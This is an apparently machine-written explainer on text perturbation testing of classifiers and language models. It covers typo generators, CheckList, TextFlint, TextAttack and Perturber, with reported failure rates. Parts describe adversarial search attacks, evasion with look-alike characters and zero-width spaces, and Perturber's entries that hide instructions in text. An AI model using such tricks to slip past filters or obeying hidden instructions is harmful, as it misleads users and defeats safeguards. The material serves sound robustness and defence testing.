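# Text Perturbation Tests for Classifiers and Language Models: Families, Severity and Prompt Format

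## What a text perturbation test is and why text is harder than images

A text perturbation test measures how much the answers of a text classifier or a language model depend on details of the input that should not matter. The tester takes a text with a known correct answer, makes a change that does not affect that answer, such as a typo, a synonym or an extra line break, and runs the model on both versions. Benchmark questions are mostly clean and well edited, unlike the text that people type, so a benchmark score can overstate how well a model handles ordinary input.

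In one example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, a language model was asked "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" and correctly chose wind. In *perturber*, a paper on a software tool that generates such edits, Tran (2026) changed "of" to "off" and left the answer options untouched. The model then chose snow. A reader would still understand the question the same way, and a second language model, used as a judge, also rated the two versions equivalent.

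Classifiers fail in the same way. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the example of a film review that a sentiment classifier labelled positive: "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". When "beautiful" was misspelled as "beuatiful", the classifier labelled the review negative.

### Accuracy drops and flips

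Write f for the model, x for the clean input (the original text), y for the correct answer, and p for a perturbation function, which is any rule that takes a text and returns a changed one. "Swap two neighbouring letters in a randomly chosen word" is such a rule, and so is "put a blank line before the question". Over a test set of n items:

clean accuracy = (number of items with f(x) = y) / n

accuracy under p = (number of items with f(p(x)) = y) / n

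accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under p, in percentage points

flip rate = (number of items with f(p(x)) ≠ f(x)) / n

The second formula scores the changed text against the old answer y. Everything rests on y still being correct.

A model f is invariant to a perturbation p if f(p(x)) = f(x), and a flip is any item x where that fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of an invariance test from software engineering and made it one of the test types in their CheckList method. The test compares the model's two outputs and needs no correct answers, so a tester can run it on unlabelled text such as customer tweets.

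The accuracy drop can be much smaller than the flip rate, and so understate an edit's effect, because an edit can happen to correct some answers while making others wrong. In Tran's runs, swapping easily confused words ("of" and "off", "their" and "there") lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over 1,172 questions, or about ten questions, but changed around fifty answers on each model. Thirty right answers turning wrong and twenty wrong ones turning right would give roughly those two numbers.

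The edit doesn't cause every flip, either. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers on two runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their measure of sensitivity to wording as an upper bound.

### How a typo reaches the model

Changing one letter can matter because language models usually read text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a learned vector. Tokenizers mostly build their vocabulary by frequency, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*, so common words get their own token and rare strings are split into pieces.

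GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes "doctor" as a single token but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the typo into "do", "ct" and "ro". The correct spelling is very common in training data, while these fragments very rarely appear in this order. Some typos also produce fragments that are themselves rare. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" typed with a third s, which splits into "ass" and "sembly". The token "sembly" is so rare that a model has little chance to learn how to process it.

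Broken word tokens seem to explain only part of the damage. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture and data sources but different tokenizers. On noisy text (keyboard slips, deleted letters, scanning errors, missing spaces) in up to five languages, the models lost between 18 and 25 percent of their clean accuracy, so the tokenizer makes some difference. But one of the best performers still lost 18 percent, even though it used the tokenizer of ByT5, which feeds in raw bytes and has no word tokens to break.

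Some edits cause errors by giving the model a familiar but wrong token, without splitting any word into smaller tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models got it wrong, though both words are ordinary tokens. One of Tran's "off" flips left the token count unchanged at twenty.

There is also direct evidence that models can cope with unfamiliar token splits. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) kept the text identical and changed only how it was split into tokens, for instance feeding in "probable" as "prob" plus "able". The models usually still did the task, and in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, this ability grew during training. It never became complete, as the model's internal states still differed between splits and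 some answers changed. Tokenization explains how a small typo becomes a large change in the model's input, but it is a poor guide to which typo will flip the answer.

### Why the image recipe does not carry over

Image recognition has two established tests of this kind. The first applies ordinary damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied fifteen types of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, including fog, snow, blur and digital noise, each at five levels of severity. The second changes each pixel by a small amount chosen to mislead the classifier and keeps the total change below a fixed bound. If the bound is low enough, the original and altered pictures look the same to a person, so the correct label cannot have changed and does not need to be rechecked.

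Text has no such guarantee. A pixel can become a fraction of a percent brighter, but the smallest possible text edit is one character, which a careful reader can usually see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, conclude that "indistinguishable" has no clear counterpart in text. This is slightly too strong, because swapping a Latin "a" for the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or inserting a zero-width space, changes the underlying characters without changing how the page looks. But these edits are a small part of the subject, and testing with them doesn't show how a model handles typos or synonyms.

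Keeping an edit small does not guarantee that it preserves meaning either. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters only a few letters but changes the meaning completely, whereas "5umm3r's" is ugly but means the same thing. A limit on the number of changed characters, the obvious text equivalent of the pixel bound, does not distinguish between these edits.

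Their most instructive example comes from TextFooler, a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which counted as a success for TextFooler. But someone who calls a film baffling and sappy probably did not enjoy it, so the new answer is arguably right and the test is wrong to keep scoring the text against the original label.

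Fog thick enough to hide the dog also ruins an image test, so the difference between images and text is partly one of degree. But the experimenter can thin the fog gradually until the dog is plainly visible. Swapping in a synonym can't be adjusted this way, so grading the severity of text changes takes separate work.

### Meaning and label are different things to preserve

The formulas above require label preservation, which holds when an edit leaves the correct answer for the task unchanged. Testers usually describe their edits as "meaning-preserving" or "semantics-preserving", which is a different property: readers take the changed text to say the same thing as the original. The two properties often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

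Suppose the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues use this example to show that a perfect paraphrase may still be an invalid test item.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. A customer tweets that an airline should be the first to fly to Cuba, and the tester changes Cuba to Canada. This changes the tweet's meaning but not its sentiment, so a sentiment classifier fails the test if it changes its answer.

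Whether an edit preserves the correct label depends on the task. A misspelling doesn't affect whether a film review is positive, but it can change the label if the task is to detect spelling errors. Pruthi and colleagues chose sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection because changing one or two characters does not alter the correct answer in those tasks.

Papers blur the terms "semantics-preserving" and "label-preserving", so the definition a paper gives matters more than the term it uses. Romanou and colleagues call an edit semantics-preserving when it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it, which is label preservation. That criterion is sensible for an accuracy test, but it does not establish that readers would find the two texts identical in meaning. Human raters often judge that machine-made synonym swaps change the meaning.

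### Random edits and searched edits

Two testers can use the same kind of edit and report very different numbers, depending on how they pick the edit. Random perturbation estimates average behaviour. The tester applies a randomly chosen typo, records the result, and repeats. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as expected accuracy over the corruptions that occur in practice. An adversarial search looks for the worst case by trying many permitted edits to the same text and keeping one that makes the model fail.

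Pruthi and colleagues write the worst case as a formula. Let A(x) be the set of all permitted edits of the text x. Then

worst-case accuracy = (number of items with f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)) / n

In a worst-case search, the classifier fails an item if any permitted edit makes it answer wrongly. One such test used BERT, a language model from 2018, after further training to classify film reviews. Each edit swapped, dropped, inserted or mistyped a single letter inside a word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last letters unchanged. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3 percent on clean reviews to 45.8 percent when the search could choose one edit per review, and to 24.6 percent with two. The true worst-case accuracy with two edits may be even lower, because the search was greedy. It kept the most damaging first edit and then looked for a second, so it could miss more damaging combinations.

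Ribeiro and colleagues swapped neighbouring characters in airline tweets without searching for harmful swaps, and a BERT model trained on film reviews from the same collection failed 5.2 percent of the time. When Pruthi and colleagues restricted their search to swaps, accuracy fell from 90.3 to 64.1 percent. The texts and measures differ, so the gap is not a clean estimate of what searching adds, but we should expect a gap in this direction. Suppose a review allows a hundred edits, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of changing the model's prediction. A random edit would then change the prediction 1 percent of the time, while an exhaustive search would find an edit that does so about 63 percent of the time. Real edits are not independent, but the example shows how a model can be fairly reliable on average and still be easy to break on purpose.

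It also means that the result of a search depends on how many distinct options it has. An older type of model in the same experiments had a fixed list of words and treated every unknown string as the same "unknown" symbol, so most misspellings of "beautiful" were the same input to it. Its accuracy fell from 79.2 to 58.6 percent, a much smaller loss than BERT's, although it was less accurate than BERT on clean text.

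Morris and colleagues describe an attack by its goal, such as causing any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, and the constraints that the edited text must satisfy. Loosening the constraints raises the success rate even when the search is no better. TextFooler's reported advantage over an earlier attack turned out to come from looser constraints.

Whether the worst case or the average matters depends on who will write the text. Spammers search for misspellings that get past a filter, so the worst case is the relevant figure for a spam filter. The average is the relevant figure when the writer isn't trying to fool the model, such as a student typing a question on a phone.

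Models newer than BERT still have this problem. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their word-level edits included typos and split or merged words. The most damaging type of word-level edit lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's, with reasoning set to minimal, by 9.3. These figures lie between an average and a true worst case because they use the worst type of edit for each benchmark, not the worst edit for each question.

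### The families of changes

A perturbation family is a set of changes made by one kind of operation. Catalogues group perturbations differently. Tran's tool has 68 perturbations in eleven families, while Romanou and colleagues use four groups. Five families cover most of the research, and they can make a text's original label wrong in different ways.

Character changes include typos, dropped letters, altered case and look-alike symbols. A reader can usually undo them, unless the result is another real word, as when "week" becomes "weak". Word changes replace, delete or insert whole words. Synonym substitution is the most common, and a single badly chosen word can reverse the correct label. Paraphrasing rewrites the sentence, for example by changing its grammar or translating it into another language and back. The result tends to read naturally, but its meaning can shift in ways that are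 hard to spot.

Dialect changes rewrite the text in a regional or social variety of the language. Unlike typos, they introduce no mistakes. Some speakers write this way, and a model that does worse on such text serves them worse. Format changes keep the question's wording but alter parts of the prompt that carry no task content, such as spacing, separators and the labels on answer options. They are the least likely to change the correct answer, but they can still change measured accuracy.

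## CheckList, TextFlint and later test suites

Testing a model with these families requires choosing the changes, writing code to apply them and deciding what counts as a failure. Test suites package this work. The best known is CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2020 as both a method for planning tests and a program for generating them. Later suites added many more kinds of change. A tool from 2026 addresses the problem that two studies reporting on "typos" have often made different edits.

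### The CheckList matrix

CheckList treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same tests run on a research model and on a commercial service whose workings are secret.

The tester starts by drawing a table. Each row is a capability, meaning something the model should be able to do with language. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to begin with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness (typos and irrelevant additions), named entities such as people and places, fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency. Each column is one of three test types:

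- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour. It imitates the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the answer alone and checks that it does.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the answer a particular way, or at least not push it the opposite way.

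The tester then fills in the cells, some with several tests and some with none. Perturbations belong to the second and third columns, and typos are only part of one row. Each test's failure rate is the number of failing cases divided by the total number of cases.

### One test of each type

Take a sentiment classifier that gives each text x a probability s(x) of being positive, and turns that probability into a label.

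For a minimum functionality test of negation, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a word list for each gap. Suppose the negations are "didn't" and "can't say I", the verbs are "love" and "like", and the things are "food", "flight" and "service". The software generates all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, including "I didn't love the food". All twelve sentences are negative by construction, so nobody has to label them individually. If the classifier labels nine of them positive or neutral, its failure rate is 75 percent. On the published negation test, Google's commercial classifier had a failure rate of 76.4 percent.

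Real word lists are longer, and the software helps the tester write them. When the tester types "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse the lists in other templates.

An invariance test starts from existing text. A customer tweets "I miss the #nerdbird in San Jose", and the software changes San Jose to Denver. The classifier fails if its label changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1:

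label(p(x)) ≠ label(x) and |s(p(x)) − s(x)| > 0.1

CheckList counts a fall from 0.70 to 0.30 that changes the label as a failure, but not a fall from 0.52 to 0.47, even if the label changes, because the classifier was undecided to begin with. Its invariance failure rate therefore can't exceed the flip rate on the same texts and will often be lower, so the two rates shouldn't be compared directly. Google's classifier failed 20.8 percent of the place-name cases.

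For a directional test, the software adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline. The classifier fails if the text becomes noticeably more positive:

s(p(x)) − s(x) > 0.1

Under this rule the score doesn't have to fall, since a furious tweet may already score close to zero. Google's classifier failed even this easy test 34.6 percent of the time.

### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the sentiment tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after further training on film reviews. Here are some of the failure rates, in percent.

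| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add random links and user names | invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change person names | invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
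| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "The company is Australian." | minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

The classifiers did worst on plain sentences written to test a single skill. All three companies sold their classifiers for use on social media, but none could reliably handle a negation at the end of a sentence. Random typos caused far fewer failures, so a tester who ran only the perturbations would have missed the biggest faults.

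Except where the right answer was "neutral", the two research models did better than the commercial ones on almost every test, even though they were trained on film reviews and the tests were about airlines. Their neutral results, in the last row, are weak evidence of how well they handle language. They were trained only on positive and negative labels, so they would rarely give a probability between one third and two thirds, the range the researchers counted as neutral.

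An ordinary test set can also hide failures on negation. About 18 percent of the film-review validation sentences contain a negation. BERT classified 91.5 percent of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9 percent, but both failed on simple negations from the templates. Presumably most of the negated film-review sentences contain other clues to the sentiment.

The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. One was deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, where both models had beaten the human score on the usual benchmark. BERT failed 98 percent of pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before", which it treated as duplicates. Swapping the order of the two questions, which doesn't affect whether they are duplicates, changed its answer 4.4 percent of the time. The other task was reading comprehension, where a larger BERT read texts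 such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who was the doctor. It wrongly picked the man 89.1 percent of the time, but when the names were exchanged, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2 percent of the time.

All of these models are now old, and their failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still used. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) adapted CheckList's tests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and still found failures, though it used only 50 texts for each of two tasks.

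### Do testers find more bugs with it?

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList with users, starting with a session of about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already tested its model against public benchmarks and its own collections of negations and emojis. During the session, the team came up with roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also thought of cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou". The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because there was no comparison group and the paper's first author worked at Microsoft Research.

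In the second study, 18 people with some experience of language models, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing BERT on the Quora task. A third of them, the control group, got no guidance, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
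| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Templates gave participants forty times as many cases but helped them find less than one extra bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in a group. Most of the gain came from a page of short descriptions of what to look for. Participants rated the seriousness of the bugs they found, which could have inflated the ratings, but a new person who re-rated the bugs gave nearly identical totals.

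All participants in this study wrote only minimum functionality tests because time was short, so the study provides no evidence about invariance or directional tests. It does provide good evidence for planning tests by capability.

### Why invariance and directional tests need no labels

Directional tests, like invariance tests, compare two outputs of the same model, so they also work on unlabelled text. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method.

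Metamorphic testing is a way to test a program when nobody knows its correct output. Racharak and colleagues give the example of a search engine. No one can say how many results a search for "software" should return, but it should return more than a search for "software testing". If it returns fewer, the tester has found a bug without knowing either correct number.

In their notation, f is the change to the input and g is the change that ought to follow in the output. The program P passes on the input x if

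P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

The function g leaves the output unchanged in an invariance test and turns yes into no in a test that reverses a yes-or-no question. CheckList's directional tests usually require an inequality instead, as with the tweet that must not become more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't need labels, so they can be built from any text, but a model can pass them by being consistently wrong. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything passes every invariance test and every directional test that only requires a score not to rise. Failure rates on these tests are therefore informative only alongside evidence that the model performs the task reasonably well.

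The second problem arises when the tester specifies the wrong relation between the two answers. Racharak and colleagues, for example, change "common" to "not uncommon" in the question "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" and class this as a negation that should reverse the answer. But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so the right answer is no both times. The test therefore fails a model that understands the double negative and passes one that reverses its answer merely because of the word "not".

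Errors like this mean that even a perfect classifier would fail some cases. Suppose a tester changes place names in 1,000 tweets, and in 40 of them the change really does alter the sentiment, perhaps because the new place had just suffered a disaster. A perfect classifier would then fail 4 percent of the cases, which is about RoBERTa's failure rate on character swaps. A few bad test items matter little when the failure rate is 50 percent, but a difference between 3 and 5 percent isn't reliable unless somebody has checked a sample by hand.

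### TextFlint

CheckList leaves most of the test-writing to its users. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to supply ready-made tests in *TextFlint*. It covers twelve language tasks in English and Chinese, with 20 universal transformations, which suit most tasks, and 60 task-specific ones.

TextFlint's universal transformations include keyboard slips, scanning errors, synonyms, contractions, and translation into another language and back. Its task-specific transformations often change the meaning on purpose. To test a program that labels parts of speech, TextFlint can turn "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence is nonsense, but "imponderable" is still a noun, so the correct labels stay the same. The same edit would be useless for testing a translation program.

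Other task-specific changes alter the correct answer too. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model given "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" might have to classify the sentiment toward the burgers alone. TextFlint rewrites the sentence as "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which should change the answer from positive to negative. CheckList would call this a directional test. The companion test changes only the description of the fries, from crispy to soggy, so the answer should stay positive.

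Besides transformations, the suite includes 16 adversarial attacks and subpopulations, which are unedited slices of the original test data, such as the longest or shortest fifth of the texts. Users list the changes they want in a configuration file and can chain several together. The software applies them, runs the model and produces a report.

#### The human ratings

Gui and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and changed texts for each transformation in each task, about 50,000 texts in total. Three native speakers scored each text from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether it is reasonable and reads as if a native speaker wrote it) and for grammaticality (whether it follows the rules of the language).

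Most scores fell only a little. On reading-comprehension passages, for example, simulated scanning errors lowered grammaticality from 3.76 to 3.41 and plausibility from 3.36 to 3.30. The original passages had not scored especially well, so the raters were either strict or inattentive.

The bigger limitation is that neither scale measures whether the text keeps its meaning or its correct answer. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered plausibility on those passages from 3.36 to 3.23, hardly more than the scanning errors did, because an antonym can reverse a sentence's meaning and leave it fluent. These ratings are rough evidence of naturalness, and a tester still needs to check the label separately.

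#### The large evaluation

Gui and colleagues transformed 24 standard datasets into 6,903 new ones and ran 95 models on them, for more than 67,000 evaluations. Almost every model performed worse on the transformed data. The averages below cover eight to ten models each. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations), which uses F1, a score that penalises both missed names and false alarms.

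| Task and change | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect sentiment: reverse the opinion of the target | 86.8 | 31.2 |
| Aspect sentiment: reverse the opinion of something else | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| Named entities: misspell the names | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| Named entities: use a name of another category | 91.1 | 44.3 |
| Inference: change a number so the answer changes | 86.0 | 50.6 |
| Inference: replace words with synonyms | 87.2 | 80.7 |

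Inference here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Scores fall most after edits that target the inference itself, and several of those edits change the correct answer. Typos and synonyms lower scores by 6 to 9 points. "Robustness" is a poor name for what the first row measures, because a model that ignored the edit would get nearly everything wrong. The row shows that the models were not sensitive enough to the words about the burgers.

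The headline claim that BERT lost more than 50 percent of its accuracy on aspect sentiment, named entities and inference holds fully only for aspect sentiment, where the score fell from 90.4 to 37.2. For named entities, the fall from 91.4 to 44.4 is more than 50 percent of the original score but less than 50 percentage points. For inference, no published result for the standard BERT shows a fall that large by either measure, and the worst single change lowered the score from 83.0 to 49.2.

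Gui and colleagues also tested combinations of changes. For inference, changing numbers lowered scores by an average of 35.4 points, substituting synonyms by 6.5, and doing both by 37.7. The combined drop was larger than either separate drop but smaller than their sum, and the averages for named entities show the same pattern. They stress one exception, which looks like a mistake in copying a table. They report that a model called TENER lost 45.6 points to a combination of unfamiliar names and spelling errors, far more than the sum of the separate losses, given as 20.2 and 11.0. Elsewhere in the paper, TENER's loss from unfamiliar names is 35.7 points, and the 20.2 belongs to a different model. With the right figure, the separate losses add up to 46.7, slightly more than the combined loss, so TENER fits the pattern.

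TextFlint can also generate extra training data to repair the faults it finds. Gui and colleagues report that this significantly improved performance on the three aspect-sentiment tests, and average accuracy rose on all three. But after this training, BERT and an older model called MemNet had the same accuracies to within a hundredth of a point: 16.76 percent when the opinion of the target was reversed, 78.52 percent when the opinion of something else was reversed, and about 76.26 percent when the software added remarks about other things. Two unrelated models are unlikely to agree this closely unless both give the same answer to every input, like the always-positive classifier in the previous section. Their F1 scores, which give each label equal weight, are exactly what such a classifier would get. On the third test, this counted as an improvement for BERT, from 59.03 to 76.26 percent.

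### TextAttack, Robustness Gym and NL-Augmenter

Around the same time, three other toolkits each made a different part of the work easier.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) put adversarial attacks into a common structure. Researchers had mostly published each attack with its own code, sample of texts and target models, so success rates were hard to compare. TextAttack builds every attack from four parts: a goal function that defines success, a transformation that generates edits, constraints that rule some of them out, and a search method that selects which to try. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way and ran several against one small sentiment classifier. Its accuracy was 77.3 percent on clean text, 59.0 percent under the misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues, and 2.2 percent under TextFooler. The shared code also fixed small bugs that can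 spoil such tests without being noticed. Some earlier programs split the text into pieces before editing it and then replaced a piece as though it were a word, which could turn "aren't" into "aren'too".

Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, focused more on keeping track of tests. They combined subpopulations, transformations, attacks and hand-made test sets in a single interface, and let users save a collection of tests as a numbered version that others could rerun. This was needed because in September 2020 only 6 percent of the 3,301 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had any evaluation results in their documentation. In a three-hour trial with the sentiment team at the software company Salesforce, Goel and colleagues tested 172 slices of data and found worse performance on 12 of them, by up to 18 percent. Most slices showed no drop, so the 18 percent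 figure is not typical of the results.

Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) built *NL-Augmenter* by inviting researchers to submit transformations as short programs in return for co-authorship. The resulting collection has 117 transformations and 23 filters, which pick out subsets of a dataset. Contributors had to supply test cases and state which tasks and languages their code suited, and they could add a "possible-meaning-alteration" tag. The tag is a sensible addition because the person who wrote a transformation is well placed to know when it changes the meaning of a text. But it is only a warning, so anyone who runs the whole collection and averages the results will mix edits that preserve meaning with edits that may change it.

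### Perturber, and what counts as "the same" typo

By the early 2020s, testers could choose from hundreds of ready-made perturbations. But the suites defined perturbations with the same name differently, and many researchers still wrote their own. Tran argues that two studies reporting results for "typos" may therefore have tested different edits.

The suites above support his point. CheckList swaps one character with its neighbour, and a published example turns the airline's handle @JetBlue into @JeBtlue. Pruthi and colleagues never changed the first or last letter of a word. TextFlint has one transformation that inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter at random, another that uses a list of common misspellings, and a third for keyboard slips. Tran's own "realistic typos" turned "What best describes skin?" into "Whaft best describeSS skin?" and "Which is" into "hWahc is". If one study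 found that typos lowered a model's score by 2 points and another found 8, a reader couldn't tell whether the gap came from the models, the texts or the definition of "typo".

Tran built Perturber at IBM to be a shared catalogue of edits. The user supplies a text, the name of a perturbation, its settings and a seed, and Perturber returns the changed text. Each call makes only one kind of change. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, so the same seed gives the same typo every time. Perturber does not run models or compute scores.

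Its 68 entries fall into eleven families. One is a control that returns the text unchanged. Others edit words, characters or layout, switch between equivalent conventions (such as curly and straight quotation marks), or pad the text with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at either end. One family rewrites JSON schemas, the machine-readable descriptions of the fields an output should contain. Another puts an urgent or emotional phrase before the question. Two use a language model to paraphrase the text or restructure how it presents the task, and the last hides instructions in the text.

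To combine changes, a user feeds the output of one call into the next, and the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while removing the space first gives "Helloworld". The two strings split into different tokens, so a description of a test that combines case changes with merged words is incomplete unless it gives their order.

Each entry also has a flag for whether it is a natural change, one that a real user could make without altering the meaning. Eight of the 68 entries do not count as natural, including those that insert invisible instructions. People testing a system's defences can still use these eight, and everyone else can filter them out. The flag is applied loosely, since the changes counted as natural include a control character that makes text display backwards and invisible spaces between letters, which few people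 would type by accident. Tran measured how well each perturbation preserves meaning, but on only six input texts.

Edits that perturber makes by fixed rules are reproducible. Tran ran 63 such perturbations 20 times with each of five seeds, and every repeat was identical. The edits that rely on a language model, which produce most of the paraphrases, come with no such guarantee. The catalogue also deliberately has no standard selection, so two studies can both use perturber and have no edit in common. A shared definition helps only if other researchers adopt it. Testers can already compare against one other study, because perturber has an optional link to the original code for ten of the Brittlebench perturbations.

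### What a repeatable test has to specify

Someone repeating a test needs enough information to produce the same changed texts, character for character. A rule such as "swap two neighbouring letters" is not enough, because it doesn't specify whether the first letter may move, whether swapping two identical letters counts, or how to treat two-letter words.

The most important parameter is how much of the text to change. TextFlint's example configuration sets its scanning-error transformation to 0.3. A reader needs to know whether that is a share of words, a share of characters or the probability of changing each word. If it is a probability, two texts of equal length can end up with very different numbers of errors.

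If the rule involves chance, the tester should report the seed and how the program uses it. Perturber resets its random generator before every call, with a default seed of zero, so a rule that picks a word by its position can change the same position in every text of the same length. Giving each test item its own recorded seed avoids this, and repeating the whole test with several sets of seeds shows how much the result depends on them.

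Protected spans are the parts of the text that an edit must not change. In his examples from ARC-Challenge, Tran changed only the question and kept the answer options fixed. His rule for deleting common words skips question words, negations and words of logic, because dropping "not" would change the answer. TextAttack's rebuilt attacks never replace very common words such as "the". Numbers, names, quotations, code and instructions about answer format may also need protection. Two studies with the same typo rule and seed will still get different results if only one of them allows typos in the answer options.

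The last item is the software version, including the versions of its dependencies. Updating a synonym rule's dictionary or the translation model used for back-translation can change the test even if the rule, parameters and seed stay the same. If a company hosts the rewriting model, the old version may no longer be available.

The surest way to make a test repeatable is to publish the changed texts along with the recipe, as Gui and colleagues did with their 6,903 datasets. For paraphrases written by a language model, this may be the only way to repeat the test exactly. Anyone who wants to apply the same change to new questions still needs the recipe.

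## Typos and other character-level changes

A program that adds typos to a text is short, but each step involves a choice that can change the result. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MULTYPO, a generator that imitates slips on the keyboards of twelve languages and is a good starting point.

### A typo generator, step by step

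Suppose a text has n words and the tester wants a typo rate of τ, such as 0.1. The steps below follow MULTYPO but also log the edits.

1. Split the text into words and list the eligible ones. Leave out anything whose change could alter the answer or break the task, such as numbers, answer options and markers like "Question:".
2. Set the number of typos to τ × n, rounded to a whole number.
3. Draw an eligible word at random. The chance of drawing word w is √(length of w) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all eligible words, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely as a four-letter word.
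4. Choose an operation and a position in the word, and apply it. If the operation is impossible there, draw again.
5. Log the word's position, its old and new spelling, and the operation.
6. Halve that word's weight and return to step 3, until the text has enough typos or the program reaches its limit on retries.

Some typo tests leave certain parts of the text unchanged. MULTYPO skips numbers, whether written as digits or words, and any longer word that contains one. If its list of number words includes "ten", it also skips "often", which does little harm. Zhao and colleagues put typos only in the test item, not in the task instructions. For programming problems, Jain and colleagues put typos only in the docstring, the plain-language description inside a function, because a typo in the code itself would break the program.

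The typo rate can differ from the share of words that change. At a rate of 10 percent, a four-word question should get 0.4 typos, which rounds to zero, so the shortest questions stay unchanged. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, a benchmark of French typing habits, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead round at random, so 0.4 becomes one typo in some texts and none in others. MULTYPO can also alter the same word twice, so a rate of 70 percent may leave more than 30 percent of the words intact.

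The log takes almost no effort to keep. When an answer flips, a reviewer can use it to check whether the edit was harmless or changed the question.

### The operations

Here is one sentence under each of the common operations.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The café in Paris opens at noon. |
| Adjacent key | The café in Paris opems at noon. |
| Swap | The café in Paris oepns at noon. |
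| Deletion | The café in Paris opns at noon. |
| Insertion of a neighbouring key | The café in Parios opens at noon. |
| Doubled letter | The café in Paris oppens at noon. |
| Case (caps lock left on) | tHE CAFÉ IN pARIS OPENS AT NOON. |
| Spacing | The café inParis opens at noon. |
| Dropped accent | The cafe in Paris opens at noon. |
| Look-alike character | The café in Pаris opens at noon. |

In the last row, the "a" in "Paris" is a Cyrillic letter. A typing error on an English keyboard would not produce it, so this change belongs in tests of deliberate evasion.

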